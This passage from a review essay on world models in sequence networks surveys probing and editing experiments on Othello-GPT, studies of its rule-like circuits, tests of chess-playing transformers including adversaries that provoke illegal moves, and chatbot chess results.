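The linear probes had failed, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda doubted this in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, because networks consist largely of weighted sums, so a later layer can most easily use a feature that a weighted sum can extract. Looking through individual neurons, he noticed some that were active on every other move. One appeared to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on one player's turns, and to the opposite colours on the other's. This suggested that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

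A linear probe for black and white could not read colour reliably from such a code. Suppose that, for some square, one number in the activations is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc that never flips then gives +1, −1, +1, −1 as the turns alternate. A linear probe for "black" has to give this number one fixed weight, which will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. At best it can identify the empty squares and guess the colour of the other discs. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so this strategy would get about 76 per cent right, and the linear probes for black and white got 75 to 80 per cent. A nonlinear probe can combine the number with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects that the original one did so.

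Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed the idea on the synthetic network. They trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. At the best layer, the probes labelled 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 61.8 per cent for a baseline that always chose the most common colour for that square at that point in the game.

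This largely answers Mitchell's objection. A single weighted sum cannot compute which discs a series of moves has flipped, so the network must have computed it.

The new code also simplified the edits. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of running gradient descent. When they flipped a disc, the predictions had 0.10 errors on average, about the same as with the older method. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 with no edit. Gradient descent can find odd activations that happen to satisfy a probe, so it is reassuring that simple addition works as well.

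The first linear probes failed only because they sorted the discs into black and white, whereas the network sorts them into "mine" and "yours". In hindsight the network's categories are the natural ones, because they make the rules the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear depends on which feature one looks for. If a network that computed gravity stored the square of the distance between two bodies, a probe for distance would find a nonlinear representation, even though Newton's law uses the square.

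### Moves before the board

If the network always derived legal moves from the board, its representation of the board should be complete by the layer where the legal moves appear. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probe read every square correctly with the first layer at which the activations, converted directly into predictions, gave all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The trend remained when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal. The probe also became less accurate late in the game.

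Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule that ignores much of the board may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked at this stage, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves and uses its internal board to refine a rougher early guess.

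### Smaller and larger networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head played relatively well and encoded part of the board in a linearly readable form. Editing the encoded board in their networks changed the predictions only at certain layers and stages of the game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that different models had learned very similar features for the board. If unrelated architectures learn the same features, those features probably reflect the game rather than a quirk of one network. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had offered.

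That seems too strong. Models trained on the same game might resemble one another because they all learned which squares tend to occur near each other in the move lists. Similarity by itself also does not show that any of the models uses a representation of the board to predict moves.

### Several games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, examined what happens when the same moves can mean different things. They trained networks of the original size on pairs of games, with 20 million records of each. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

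- NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves, but only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line flip.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. Trapped discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

The network used a shared board code for the games rather than learning a separate model for each. When the researchers edited one game's board using the other game's probe, the edit worked nearly as well as with that game's own probe. The probe directions for Othello and Iago looked unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. Rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. When the researchers gave the network ordinary Othello games and rotated its activations,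 it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The same rotation worked at every layer but the last. The arrangement of the board code therefore does not depend on which token stands for which square.

Many move lists are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For such a list, the best prediction weights each game's legal moves by how probable that game is, much as a belief state weights hidden states. The network represented the two games most differently on the squares where their boards most often disagree. A few components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the predictions followed. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in exactly one of the two games, ordinary Othello's share was 0.48 before any edit. Pushing the components one way raised that share to 0.68, and pushing them the other way cut it to 0.01.

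DelFlank diverges from Othello much faster. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. On move lists that are legal in both games, probes recovered the Othello board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. The network's representation of the DelFlank board had decayed on these lists, where keeping it would almost never have improved predictions during training.

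### Neighbouring squares

A model could represent the state of each square without representing which squares are neighbours. An ordinary linear probe for Othello consists of 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that has a vector *r*ₛ for each square *s* and a vector *f*_c for each state *c*. The probe computes a matrix *B* whose entries are weighted sums of the activations, and its score for state *c* on square *s* is *r*ₛᵀ*B f*_c.

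This probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state, so it has to rely on something the squares have in common. With 64 numbers per square, it would just be the linear probe written another way. It still reached 99 per cent accuracy, with 56,582 parameters compared with the linear probe's 98,304. Compressing the linear probe to the same size by a standard method gave only 85 per cent.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the grid. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of this comes from the board positions themselves. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent, and with randomly coloured boards it was 3 per cent.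 The gap between 54 and 24 per cent is evidence that the network learned part of the board's geometry, even though the tokens did not encode it.

Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried a range of strengths for every test case, so this shows that a suitable edit exists without showing that one strength works for all cases. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network separates squares and states in this way.

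### Illegal moves

A model of a game should also cover how the board changes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared two legal moves by the same player in each of 1,000 positions, one that flipped exactly one disc and another that did not flip that disc. A probe's reading of the disc's owner changed after the flipping move but not after the other. The two readings differed by about 14 in log-odds on average; log-odds of 5 correspond to more than 99 per cent certainty.

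Cao and colleagues also replaced moves in real games with illegal ones and trained linear probes on the activations at that point. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. Another sorted moves into four categories: legal, illegal because the square was occupied, illegal because the move trapped nothing, and legal only for the opponent. Its accuracy was 78 per cent, where guessing would give 25. A detector that needed no labelled examples did worse. It relied on the finding that activations tend to change less than usual after an illegal move, and it gave a random illegal move a more suspicious score than a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. These results show that the activations contain information about legality, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses it.

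They also report that the probability of illegal moves climbs to 7.1 per cent by the end of the game. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate from 2022, which concerns only the most probable move. Suppose ten moves are legal, and the network assigns each a probability of 9.98 per cent and spreads the remaining 0.2 per cent over illegal squares. Its most probable move is then always legal. If we instead draw moves at random according to its probabilities, one in 500 will be illegal, and over 58 moves the chance of at least one illegal move is about 11 per cent.

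Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 whole games in this way, and 115 of them (11.5 per cent) contained an illegal move. Their main text presents the 7.1 per cent as the chance of an illegal move at a single point in the game, but their appendix defines it as the cumulative chance over the game so far, which would require an average of only about 0.13 per cent per move. The 7.1 per cent is lower than the 11.5 per cent partly because the calculation drops each game after its first illegal move.

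### From board games to language

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only on sequences can never represent the states behind them. It does not establish that language models also represent such states, and there are good reasons to be careful about concluding that they do.

Othello is a closed world with 64 squares, three possible states for each square, and rules that fit in a paragraph. A list of moves contains everything needed to work out the board. Text describes an open-ended world, omits most of it, and contains mistakes and lies. Nobody can list everything a reader of text should keep track of, or write down complete rules for how those things change. Nanda himself cautions that Othello has a known correct solution and a far smaller state space than language.

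The synthetic network also had a lot of data for such a small domain. Its twenty million training games contain more than a billion moves on the same 64 squares, and it had about 25 million parameters and nothing else to learn. Nanda thinks it probably had more capacity than the task required, while language models always have less than they could use. A language model has to share its capacity among a great many subjects, and for many of them a shallow rule that is usually right may lower the loss with less capacity than a model of the subject would need.

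The championship network gives some idea of what happens with more limited data. It trained on roughly 112,000 games, and its best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues note that later tests found it did not treat identical boards alike. Its training games were fewer and were also played to win, so it is unclear from these results which difference was responsible.

Random play may be the least language-like feature of the main experiment. When every legal move is equally likely, the only thing to learn is which moves are legal, and there are no player habits or popular openings that would improve prediction without tracking the board. Text, by contrast, is full of stock phrases and other regularities that a model can use to lower its loss without representing what the text is about. MetaOthello is a little closer to language because it mixes two sets of rules, but Chawla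 and colleagues point out that real text involves many more, few of which are stated explicitly.

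## Othello: the rules by which the network computes the board

Edits to Othello-GPT's activations showed that its later layers compute legal moves from an internal board. They did not show how the network turns a list of moves into that board, or how it turns the board into legal moves.

In the summer of 2024, a team in Nanda's research training programme examined both steps in the network trained on synthetic games, often one neuron at a time. Their best guess was that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. Their report was interim, and they could not rule out that the network also runs a single compact algorithm.

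### Which squares are empty

The network can compute which squares are occupied just by tracking which ones have appeared in the move list. One of the team's working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, describes how the first layer does this. Each of the 60 playable squares appears to have one neuron that is active only when the latest move is on that square. The neuron then pushes the residual stream away from "empty" for that square.

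The network uses attention to bring in information about earlier moves. One head copies information about the previous move, and another does so for the move before that. Other heads each attend to all of one player's earlier moves, and the note conjectures, without checking, that they do the same job for older moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first layer's attention step and 98.9 per cent after it.

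### A rule for A4

Working out who owns each disc is harder. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, starts from one moment in one game. After the first layer, the probe gave about equal odds that the disc on C4 was "mine" or "yours". After the second layer it gave the correct answer, "yours". The neuron that contributed most to the change, number 421 in the second layer, seems to follow this rule:

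*If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The four squares form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. A player who moves to A4 has often just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. All of these discs then belong to that player, so they are "yours" from the point of view of the opponent, who moves next. But A4 may have been legal because of a different line, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 need not have changed colour. The note checked the rule in 50 games:

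| Position after A4 | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "yours" | 37 | active, rightly |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | inactive, rightly |
| B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | active, wrongly |

A first-layer neuron suppresses neuron 421 when B4 is empty. Three attention heads detect whether B4 has already appeared in the move list and pass this information to the first-layer neuron. The note did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

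In the seven games where neuron 421 was wrong, later layers corrected the board. The probe's reading became right in the second layer in one game, and in the fourth or fifth in the other six. The team saw similar reversals in many games, as one would expect if the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always right. Neuron 421 can't be the only source of the errors, because in two of the seven games the probe already misread one of the squares after the first layer, before this neuron had any effect.

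The rule accounts for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change on C4. Two other neurons also contributed, and they too push several squares on this line towards "yours", so even one line seems to have several overlapping rules. The note's conjecture that the network computes the whole board this way is an extrapolation from one carefully studied case.

The team also worried that Othello-GPT might be unusually prone to narrow rules because it is so large for the task. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied an Othello network with 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Othello-GPT. Their method breaks activations down into recurring features without a list of features to find. Some features in the first layer were just as narrow, so spare capacity alone does not explain them. One, for example,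 represented a move on a particular square that flips the disc to its right.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs do not change colour on a given move, so the network must also carry their colours forward. Maar (2025) suggests in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that attention does this. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, and give less weight to older moves. According to Maar, the heads copy each disc's colour from the partly computed boards at those moves, with extra weight on moves where the disc flipped.

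In one example, the network's board after the first layer showed the disc on D3 as "yours" at move 19. The second layer's attention changed it to "mine", its colour before the latest move, apparently because the disc had flipped at move 16. A neuron in the same layer then marked the disc as flipped by the latest move and changed it back to "yours", which was correct.

To test the idea, Maar kept only the parts of the residual stream that encode colours and flips, along with its average value, and passed these through the attention layers. Across 64,000 games, the resulting disc colours agreed with those from the full attention output 81.8 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 97 per cent for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

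Maar then tested whether individual neurons carry out the flips. Each candidate rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. Maar assigned neurons to a rule if they were clearly more active when it applied. For each move, Maar held every neuron at its average activity except those assigned to the applicable rules. If those neurons did the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped.

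The test mostly failed. The result was no better than with every neuron held at its average, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons untouched. Maar had expected success and regards the failure as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. But the test covered only one kind of rule, its criterion for assigning neurons was loose, and Maar says the code may have had a bug. The failure also isn't evidence for a compact algorithm, since the network could compute each flip using many neurons that each have a small effect.

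### From the board to legal moves

The evidence for narrow rules is stronger in the second step. The team counted 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make a move at one end of the line legal, and looked for neurons that detect these patterns.

In the network, 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns that all make the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and 1 is perfect. Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that serve several moves raised coverage to 90.6 per cent.

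These figures probably understate the coverage. The board has 1,036 lines of three or more squares, counting each direction separately, and 76 of them start on a centre square, which is never empty. Excluding those 76 lines, the shares would be about 81 and 98 per cent.

Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average, and changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03 per cent. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent. The team suggests that these last neurons lower the probability of moves that have been given too much, since the best prediction gives every legal move an equal probability.

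Some other neurons respond mainly to the move number. They may encode the cruder pattern that corner and edge moves are impossible or unlikely at the start of a game and more likely to be legal later. This pattern helps the network predict moves without using the board state.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. They turned each tree into a logical description, such as "C1 is empty and D2 is yours and E3 is mine, or ...". In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

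When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. The trees had therefore captured most of what these neurons contribute.

Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test, with less clear-cut results. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose descriptions matched one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where another pattern did. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second. The neurons contribute to the predictions their descriptions suggest, but in most cases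 the network still gave the move a fair amount of probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

Some of the gap may come from the trees, which could test only four conditions in sequence. Checking that a move traps three discs takes five tests: one for the empty square, three for the opponent's discs and one for the disc at the far end.

### What eight layers can compute

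Readers of the 2024 report objected in the online discussion that a good algorithm in a transformer may have to consist of narrow, unreliable rules.

A transformer can't track a whole game the way a person does, by updating the previous board after each move. Li and colleagues explain that, at each position, a layer can use only what the previous layer computed there and at earlier positions. If the network finishes the board for move 20 in the sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can first use that board in the seventh layer, and the computation for move 22 can use the result in the eighth, which is the last. No layer is left for move 23. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

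The network therefore has to work on all the boards at once, using unfinished versions of the earlier ones. It can revise them about eight times. Maar's results are consistent with this, since at each layer the network's board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. Longer games may need more revisions than the network has layers.

This makes the A4 rule look more sensible. Early in the computation, the network has an almost complete record of which squares are occupied, but not yet of who owns the discs. The rule uses only the latest move and the occupied squares, and later layers can correct its errors.

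The other part of the objection is that any algorithm looks like a collection of local checks when it runs in parallel. Adding two binary numbers by hand means carrying digits from right to left, but a parallel circuit can work out every carry at once. There is a carry into a column if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. For 64-digit numbers, this takes about 2,000 checks. Someone who examined them one by one might conclude that the circuit had no method for addition, only a long list of special cases.

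### Is there a short description of the rules?

The useful question, then, is whether a description much shorter than the list would generate all the rules. For the legal-move patterns, there is one. A move on square *s* is legal if *s* is empty and, for some direction *d* and some *k* ≥ 1,

*s* + *d*, …, *s* + *kd* are all "yours", and *s* + (*k* + 1)*d* is "mine".

Here *s* + *d* is the next square in direction *d*. This rule generates every pattern the team counted, so finding hundreds of pattern neurons is not evidence against the network using an algorithm. We would expect roughly these neurons if someone had written the rule out for every square. The circuit for empty squares also has a short description, because it treats all 60 squares in much the same way.

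It is less clear whether the rules for ownership follow a general pattern. The team reports that the A4 rule does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, but other places could have matching neurons of their own. The best places to look are D1, E8 and H5, which are equivalent to A4 because the starting position stays the same when reflected in either diagonal or rotated 180 degrees. If each had a neuron with the same conditions and similar strength, and this held for other rules too, one short recipe could describe them all. The team left the search for similar rules to later work.

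A stronger test would be to write such a recipe, use it to generate the rules for a whole layer, and replace the real neurons with those rules. Singh and colleagues did not test this, because they fitted a separate replacement tree to each neuron. The network may also not be entirely uniform, since they found that switching off neurons had less specific effects on the 12 squares around the centre.

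Another test would be to remove a particular pattern from the training data, for example by leaving out every game in which a move to A4 traps discs on B4 and C4. The network should then fail on that pattern if it learned separate rules for each place, but not if it learned a general rule for trapping discs. Li and colleagues left out all games beginning with C5, but their experiment did not test this, because the same local patterns still occur in games with other openings.

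Even if the first two tests gave positive results, the network might have learned a separate copy of the same rule at each equivalent square. These copies could arise simply because the training data contains the same kinds of games for each square. Researchers could then describe the rules compactly, but the network would have no general rule that it could apply to a new case.

### One board, many rules

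The network uses many rules to compute the board, but they all contribute to a single representation, which the neurons that detect legal moves read. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square on the sixth layer's output, removed the directions that probe used, and trained a new one on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the level of random guessing, so the network has no second copy of the board that a linear probe can read.

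The same representation of the board can also go with different rules for changing the board, as in the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games at once. Lee and colleagues found a compact description of the board representation, but they did not study how it relates to the way the network computes the board.

Othello-GPT appears to have both a world model and a "bag of heuristics", which people sometimes treat as rival explanations. It represents the board accurately and its predictions depend on that representation, but the best current evidence is that it computes much of the representation piecemeal. This is enough for a world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's weak sense, but not for a stricter definition that also requires a compact representation of how states change.

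The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent impossible boards, and the results are good evidence that its rules for finding legal moves are general. But the edits bypassed its rules for computing the board, so they are no evidence that those rules would work equally well on patterns of play it had never seen.

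## Chess: networks trained on game records and attempts to make them fail

Researchers have used chess to test whether a network's rules for computing a board hold up in unfamiliar kinds of play. Chess is also harder to track than Othello. A square can be in 13 states instead of three (empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour), and each kind of piece moves differently. A move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack, so whether a pawn can advance may depend on a bishop on the far side of the board.

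The legal moves in chess depend on more than which pieces are on which squares. Castling, in which the king and a rook move together, is legal only if neither has moved. If White's king steps from e1 to e2 and later returns, the board may look the same as it did, but White can no longer castle. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn can capture it as if it had advanced one, but only on the next move. A probe that reads only the 64 squares will miss such facts.

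### Asking where a piece can go

The use of board games to test whether language models track a state goes back to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021). They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so that "f1b5" moves a piece from f1 to b5, and made each square a single token. They could then test the network without a probe, by giving it a starting square such as "f1" after any partial game and seeing which square it predicted next. If f1 holds a bishop and the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of the piece, because bishops move only diagonally.

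Transformers trained from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games were tested on 1,000 positions from deep in unseen games. When prompted with the piece that the player actually moved next, they predicted a legal destination square 74.0, 92.9 and 97.7 per cent of the time, respectively. When prompted with another movable piece, chosen at random, they did so 65.5, 85.8 and 91.9 per cent of the time. Players seldom make pointless moves, so the second test depends more on the rules and less on familiar play.

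More training data also changed the kinds of error. In the second test, moves that were impossible for the type of piece being moved fell from 173 with the smallest training set to 4 with the largest. Moves through a blocking piece fell only from 90 to 26, and moves that left the king in check from 80 to 49. The network had learned what stood on the starting square but was still weak on rules that involve several squares. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that it may have copied the way players avoid check without learning a general procedure.

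### The board and the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two such networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, with single characters as tokens, and examined their internal workings. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It scored 64 per cent against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest level, which has an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, each differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying stored games.

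Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Karvonen's players were trying to win, like those in the Othello championship games, so training on games played to win does not by itself prevent a network from forming a board representation that probes can read.

Karvonen tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board by finding a piece it was about to move and subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent.

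Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen landing on the square it had occupied. This suggests that the edit did more than discourage the network from moving that piece. However, the edit also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect the players' skill. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent when the network had random weights. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. In normal games, this raised the network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while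 subtracting the difference cut the score to 11.9 per cent.

The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as played by weak players. The network could apparently play better than it did, but was predicting the moves that weak players would make.

### Playing to provoke an illegal move

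A high rate of legal moves in ordinary games says little about unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence. One counterexample is enough to refute soundness, so they built an adversary to look for one:

1. The network receives a ten-move opening from its training games.
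2. The adversary, playing White, considers each of its legal moves and computes how much probability the network would then give to illegal replies.
3. It plays the move that makes illegal replies most probable, and the network answers with its own preferred move.
4. Play continues until the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over, or until the game really ends.

They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six sets of games and four training methods. The table covers ordinary next-token prediction. Its last two columns give the share of 1,000 games in which the network failed. The adversary here used the combined probability of the likely illegal replies.

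| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

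None of the networks was sound. The Lichess network looks the most robust, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it merely steered games back to familiar positions by playing sensible moves. To test this, they replaced the openings with random legal moves. Before this change, a version of the adversary that considers only the most likely illegal reply had succeeded against this network in about 39 per cent of games. After 20, 40 and 60 random moves, its success rate was 66.7, 78.5 and 86.4 per cent.

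The likely explanation for the illegal moves is that the network's rules for tracking the board, or for finding legal moves on it, are partly fitted to the positions that people reach. Karvonen's result about skill cannot explain them, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves from anyone. A network that imitates weak players should play badly, but even those players' records contain no illegal moves.

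Wrongly predicting the end of a game is weaker evidence against a world model than making an illegal move. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns after a blunder, so the network may be reasonably predicting a resignation. When the Lichess network chose the moves for both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected, 21.2 per cent of games failed because of a wrongly predicted ending and only 3.0 per cent because of an illegal move.

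Game length also affects how often the networks fail. One Lichess network, which learned to give equal probability to every legal move, failed in 91.4 per cent of games against random play. Illegal moves account for 15.1 percentage points of this and false endings for 1.6. The rest presumably came from games that ran past 150 moves, the longest in training, where such networks suddenly become unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of length. The failures don't establish this, because the architecture learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and untrained vectors could disrupt even a good board representation. But networks with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position in the sequence differently, were even less sound, and most of their errors came before move 150.

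### Does the network act on the board in the probe?

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that picks whichever move most increases the error of a board probe. Against the Lichess network it succeeded in only about 6 per cent of games, fewer than random moves did. It should have worked well if the network chose its moves from the board that the probe decodes. Only 19.3 per cent of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move the network made.

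Training a network to report the board alongside its moves made the probes almost perfectly accurate when the training set was large, but hardly made the network's play more sound. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have little or no causal role in most of the networks.

The two studies looked at different layers, which would explain why this result seems to contradict Karvonen's successful edits. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, after which no layer remains to compute legal moves from a board. Karvonen's figures also show that edits to the last layer have little effect. In his eight-layer network, 85.5 per cent of moves were legal on the altered board when only the fifth layer was edited. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5 per cent, hardly better than the 41.0 per cent with no edit.

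So the last-layer board is probably left over from earlier layers, while a board in the middle layers does affect the moves. It is still unclear why the network fails under attack. Its middle-layer board may be wrong at those moments, or the board may be right but the network may choose moves from it incorrectly. Repeating the attack with a middle-layer probe would help distinguish these explanations.

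### Illegal moves by chatbots

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Gary Marcus used chess to argue that large language models have no world models, which he defines as persistent, stable and updatable representations of a set of entities. He argues that a chatbot can play the opening by repeating common sequences, but that by the middle of the game there are too many positions for this, and it begins to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which it tried to make that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got illegal moves from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, after four and six moves.

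Marcus wrote that he knew of no solid case of a world model extracted from such a system except Othello, but Karvonen had published his chess result the year before. That result shows that the failures of chatbots are not an unavoidable result of next-token prediction. It does not show that ChatGPT tracks a chessboard, since game records are a small part of the text a general model learns from.

An occasional illegal move does not show that a model tracks nothing about the board. There are 4,032 ways to pair a starting square with a different ending square, and a typical middlegame position has 30 or 40 legal moves, so a blind guess would be legal about once in a hundred tries. One of o3's errors was a pawn capture that would have been legal if the pawn had not been blocking an attack on its own king. A model with a mostly correct representation of the board could easily make that mistake.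 Marcus's argument is stronger if a world model has to be reliable, because even networks trained on millions of chess games fall short of that standard.

### Chess in late 2026

Language models have improved a good deal at chess since Marcus wrote. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat a player making random moves, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves. It rated o3, on its low reasoning setting, at 758. By November 2026, chessbenchllm's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games. Its legal-move rate appears to have been 99.5 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had played only 11 games. If errors were independent, a model with a 99.5 per cent rate would still attempt an illegal move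 within 40 moves in about 18 per cent of games.

Weaker models still do far worse. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 chose legal moves only about half the time, and that prompting for longer explanations did not reliably help. Reasoning before answering seems to matter. In December 2025, several models running with little or no reasoning forfeited games on chessbenchllm within 14 moves by making a second illegal move. A model that reasons at length can write out the position as it goes, so it does not need to hold a board in its activations to play legally.

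Many tests also give the model the current position. In *Game Arena* (2026), models receive a code for the current board and the moves so far at every turn, so they do not need to reconstruct the board from the moves to play legally.

The same is true of QUEEN, a model of about four billion parameters that Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) introduced in October in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a small language model to the internal layers of a strong chess network and trained the connection on questions about the board, including boards up to eight moves ahead. They then had the model analyse the positions after its candidate moves, combined those analyses into one explanation, and trained the model on it. After seven rounds of this, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730 and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201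 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071.

QUEEN explained chess less well than it played. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and scored its own 3.61. QUEEN also depended on the chess network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced that network in an early version with a written list of the pieces, the share of tactical puzzles in which the first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9 to 9.7 per cent. QUEEN is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn to use another network's model of chess, but not that it can build one from game records.

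## Street directions in Manhattan: correct routes from an incoherent map

The adversary that Balogh and Jelasity built for chess tested for illegal moves, not for coherence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal measures of coherence and applied them mainly to networks that give turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always named a legal turn, but they often treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places.

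### Recovering an automaton

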